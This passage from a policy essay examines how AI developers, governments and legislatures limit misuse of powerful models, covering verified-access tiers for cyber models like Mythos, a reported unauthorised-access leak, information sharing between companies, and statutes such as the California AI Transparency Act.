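Defense Access also deals with stolen keys better than ordinary accounts do. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. Defense Access customers must replace their keys at least every seven days, so a thief would lose access within a week unless they could steal the new one. Anthropic will ban long-lived keys in that tier from 15 December 2026. Customers who use the two higher tiers through Anthropic's developer console must already have keys turned off.

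Resale is harder too. A security firm needs separate approval before it uses the programme for clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve any product that lets the firm's customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI's similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, prohibits resale and any access for outside users. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to OpenAI's specialised model, and OpenAI says approved individuals may have to verify their identity and use hardware security keys. These prohibitions are still contract terms, but the company knows who agreed to them, and a customer who breaks them risks losing valuable access.

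The benefits can be large. Anthropic first gave an early version of Mythos, called Mythos Preview, to a limited group of companies so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

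The early release also showed how such a restriction can fail. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The report relied on one unnamed person and documents Bloomberg had seen. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from details in an earlier leak. The group had apparently not used the model for attacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of employees at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the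 model, but a leak to a chat group is weak evidence of that.

Approval also favours established organisations. Individuals can get only the lowest tier. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or a similar credential must show that it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers, which excludes talented newcomers. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data to watch for misuse, and a security team's prompts may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion", so the programme does not prevent a company from applying its own rules unfairly.

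Keeping a model from the public works only while that model is clearly ahead of the others. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the US government in June 2026 that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws, but "not uniquely good". If they are right, restricting Mythos gives defenders some time, but attackers can use other models in the meantime.

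### When the government decides who gets access

Those experts were objecting to a government order. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework under which developers could choose to let federal agencies examine the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before their public release. Ten days later, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

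Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). By November, Anthropic was again offering a Fable model to everyone.

Identity checks and restricted release leave the company free to write the rules and waive them. Government gatekeeping addresses this weakness because an agency can block the release of a model that the company would profit from selling. The agency can also test a model against secrets the company has no right to see. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems "not in weeks but in hours". If a model can do that, fixing the systems before its release would protect them better than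 the developer's promise to ban misusers.

The June directive was a crude way of using this power. Nationality is a poor predictor of whether someone will misuse a model, and the directive applied equally to a foreign nurse working in Ohio and a foreign spy. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. A developer that doesn't know its customers' nationality can't exclude only foreigners, so an order like this also pressures companies to check everyone's documents. Anthropic said the government's security concern didn't justify the action.

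The decision also came from an administration that was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether the order was a reprisal. A better law would define which capabilities trigger a restriction, require the agency to give reasons, set a time limit, and allow an appeal.

### Sharing what each company knows

Someone banned by one company for misuse can move to another that has no record of them. Companies can address this most directly by sharing information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already exchange warnings about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to Anthropic, the forum announced plans in 2026 to include a broader range of outside organisations.

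Involving other companies matters because misusers seldom deal only with the model's developer. For this reason, the NSA, CISA and FBI included cloud platforms in their September advice, which also listed warning signs such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance. A cloud platform might see one customer sending moderate traffic to four developers' models, while each developer would see only its own quarter of that traffic, which might look normal.

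Sharing works best for details that stay the same from one service to the next, such as the hash of a known abuse image. The address of a proxy server or a stolen card number is useful until the offender replaces it, and the wording of a phishing email is hardly useful.

The main danger of sharing bans between companies is that one company's mistake could spread. If Anthropic sent every ban to its competitors and they acted on each one, a wrongly banned user could lose several services at once, and winning an appeal at Anthropic wouldn't necessarily restore the others. Competitors that jointly decide which customers to refuse may also violate competition law. These risks are smaller if companies share evidence about networks and methods, let each recipient make its own decision, and send corrections when they reverse a ban.

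Sharing information with the police or security agencies can lead to penalties that no company can impose, such as arrest. It also turns private conversations into possible evidence, and someone a classifier wrongly flags could lose much more than an account. A company can reduce that risk by having a person review each case before reporting it.

### Laws against the harmful act

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures, not companies, should distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones, through "statutory provisions, not private fiat". They also advise developers to put more effort into technical safeguards and less into contract terms that may not be enforceable.

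A statute avoids most of the problems that make a company's lawsuit hard to win. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the offender accepted any terms, that anyone owns a copyright, or that the company lost money. A statute also removes part of Judge Wu's objection in *Drew*, because a legislature has to write and debate its rules in public, whereas a company can change its usage policy at any time.

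Such laws are already in use. The San Francisco City Attorney relied on one in *People v. Sol Ecom*, against the owners of websites that offered fake nude images. The licence for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, forbids this kind of abuse, but Henderson and Lemley found no private lawsuit against people who used the generator that way. Suing a website is also more efficient, because one order affects all its customers, while a licence would have to be enforced user by user. By late 2024 prosecutors had also filed criminal complaints accusing people of using AI to make sexual images of children.

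The federal Take It Down Act punishes people who publish intimate images without consent. It also requires online platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, who has no such right under a usage policy.

Much of what usage policies forbid, such as fraud, extortion and breaking into computers, is already illegal with or without AI, so the difficulty is mostly finding the offender. A new statute would add little unless investigators had better evidence, which is one reason to combine laws with information sharing. Neither helps much against an offender in a country that won't cooperate.

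Companies can also forbid some things that statutes can't. In the United States, the First Amendment protects a good deal of false political speech from government bans. Anthropic can close the account of a customer who runs fake news sites, even where Congress would struggle to make the conduct a crime. For lawful but deceptive campaigns, the terms of service may be the strongest rule available.

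### Does a legal duty repair a weak contract?

A legislature can also require a company to put certain terms in its contracts and enforce them. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) does this for the labelling of AI-made content. It applies to generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to the amending bill *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), which postponed the start from January to August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that the first requirements took effect on 2 August.

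Providers must embed a hidden, machine-readable label in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and offer a free tool for detecting it. When a provider licenses its system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the labelling function working. If the provider knows that the licensee has disabled it, the provider has 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A provider that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to the National Law Review.

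The Act fixes two weaknesses of an ordinary licence. Companies usually don't promise anyone that they will enforce their terms, but this law requires the provider to act. It also gives the licensee a statutory duty to stop, which applies whether or not copyright protects a model's weights.

Another defect is that the provider's duty begins only when it knows about the change, so it has little reason to look. Revoking a licence doesn't delete a model that someone has downloaded, and a person who gets a copy from the licensee may have no licence to revoke. A provider that left one licence in place for 30 days past the deadline would owe $150,000, which is a small penalty for a large company.

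The required term also serves only to help people recognise AI-made content, so a licensee who keeps the label on while producing sexual images of a real person hasn't broken it. The Act doesn't cover text, so it has no effect on phishing emails. Henderson and Lemley note that many experts doubt that AI-made content can be labelled reliably.

A legislature could copy the 96-hour rule for more serious misuse, for example by requiring providers to cut off any licensee they know is running a fake-nudes website. This would help most where the provider runs the model on its own servers and can enforce the cut-off itself. For downloaded models, a direct ban on such websites would cover more people and wouldn't depend on the provider.

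### Voiding abusive terms

Newman and Sawicki want legislatures to regulate the terms for a different reason, which is to stop companies from using them to escape responsibility. Their proposals cover clauses on copyright, disputes and changes to the contract, but not the lists of forbidden uses.

In their example of what a typical user gives up, the contract contains only the dispute clauses that more than half of the tools in their study use. A user who won a claim under it would probably get no more than $100. The indemnity clauses could cost the user far more. Copyright law allows damages of up to $30,000 per work even for innocent infringement, so the provider could bill a user $300,000 if the chatbot produced ten infringing pictures.

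In their view, making companies explain such clauses more clearly wouldn't help much, because disclosure rules have a poor record and can make a harmful clause easier to enforce. They propose that legislatures declare the worst clauses void, but that may not be enough. California has refused to enforce most bans on employees joining a competitor since 1872, yet employers there kept putting them in contracts, and workers still took them seriously. Newman and Sawicki therefore suggest penalizing companies that keep using void terms, especially several at once.

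Congress has already prohibited contract clauses that stop customers from posting negative reviews, and a law could void bans on good-faith safety testing in the same way. In July 2025 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would create a right to sue over the misuse of certain data and void arbitration clauses and class-action waivers in such cases. Newman and Sawicki think the bill should also cover other one-sided terms, since a company could allow lawsuits and still cap damages at $100.

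These reforms wouldn't catch misusers directly, but they could reduce misuse because a company that has to pay when its product injures someone has a stronger reason to monitor it. The effect would be largest for harm to the company's own users, since other victims never agreed to the clauses.

Newman and Sawicki also object to clauses that let providers change their terms at any time. A complete ban on such changes could weaken safety rules, because companies add prohibitions when they discover new kinds of misuse, as Anthropic did for attacks on computer networks in 2025. A law could let companies tighten their rules on harmful uses immediately but require real consent before they reduce a user's right to sue.
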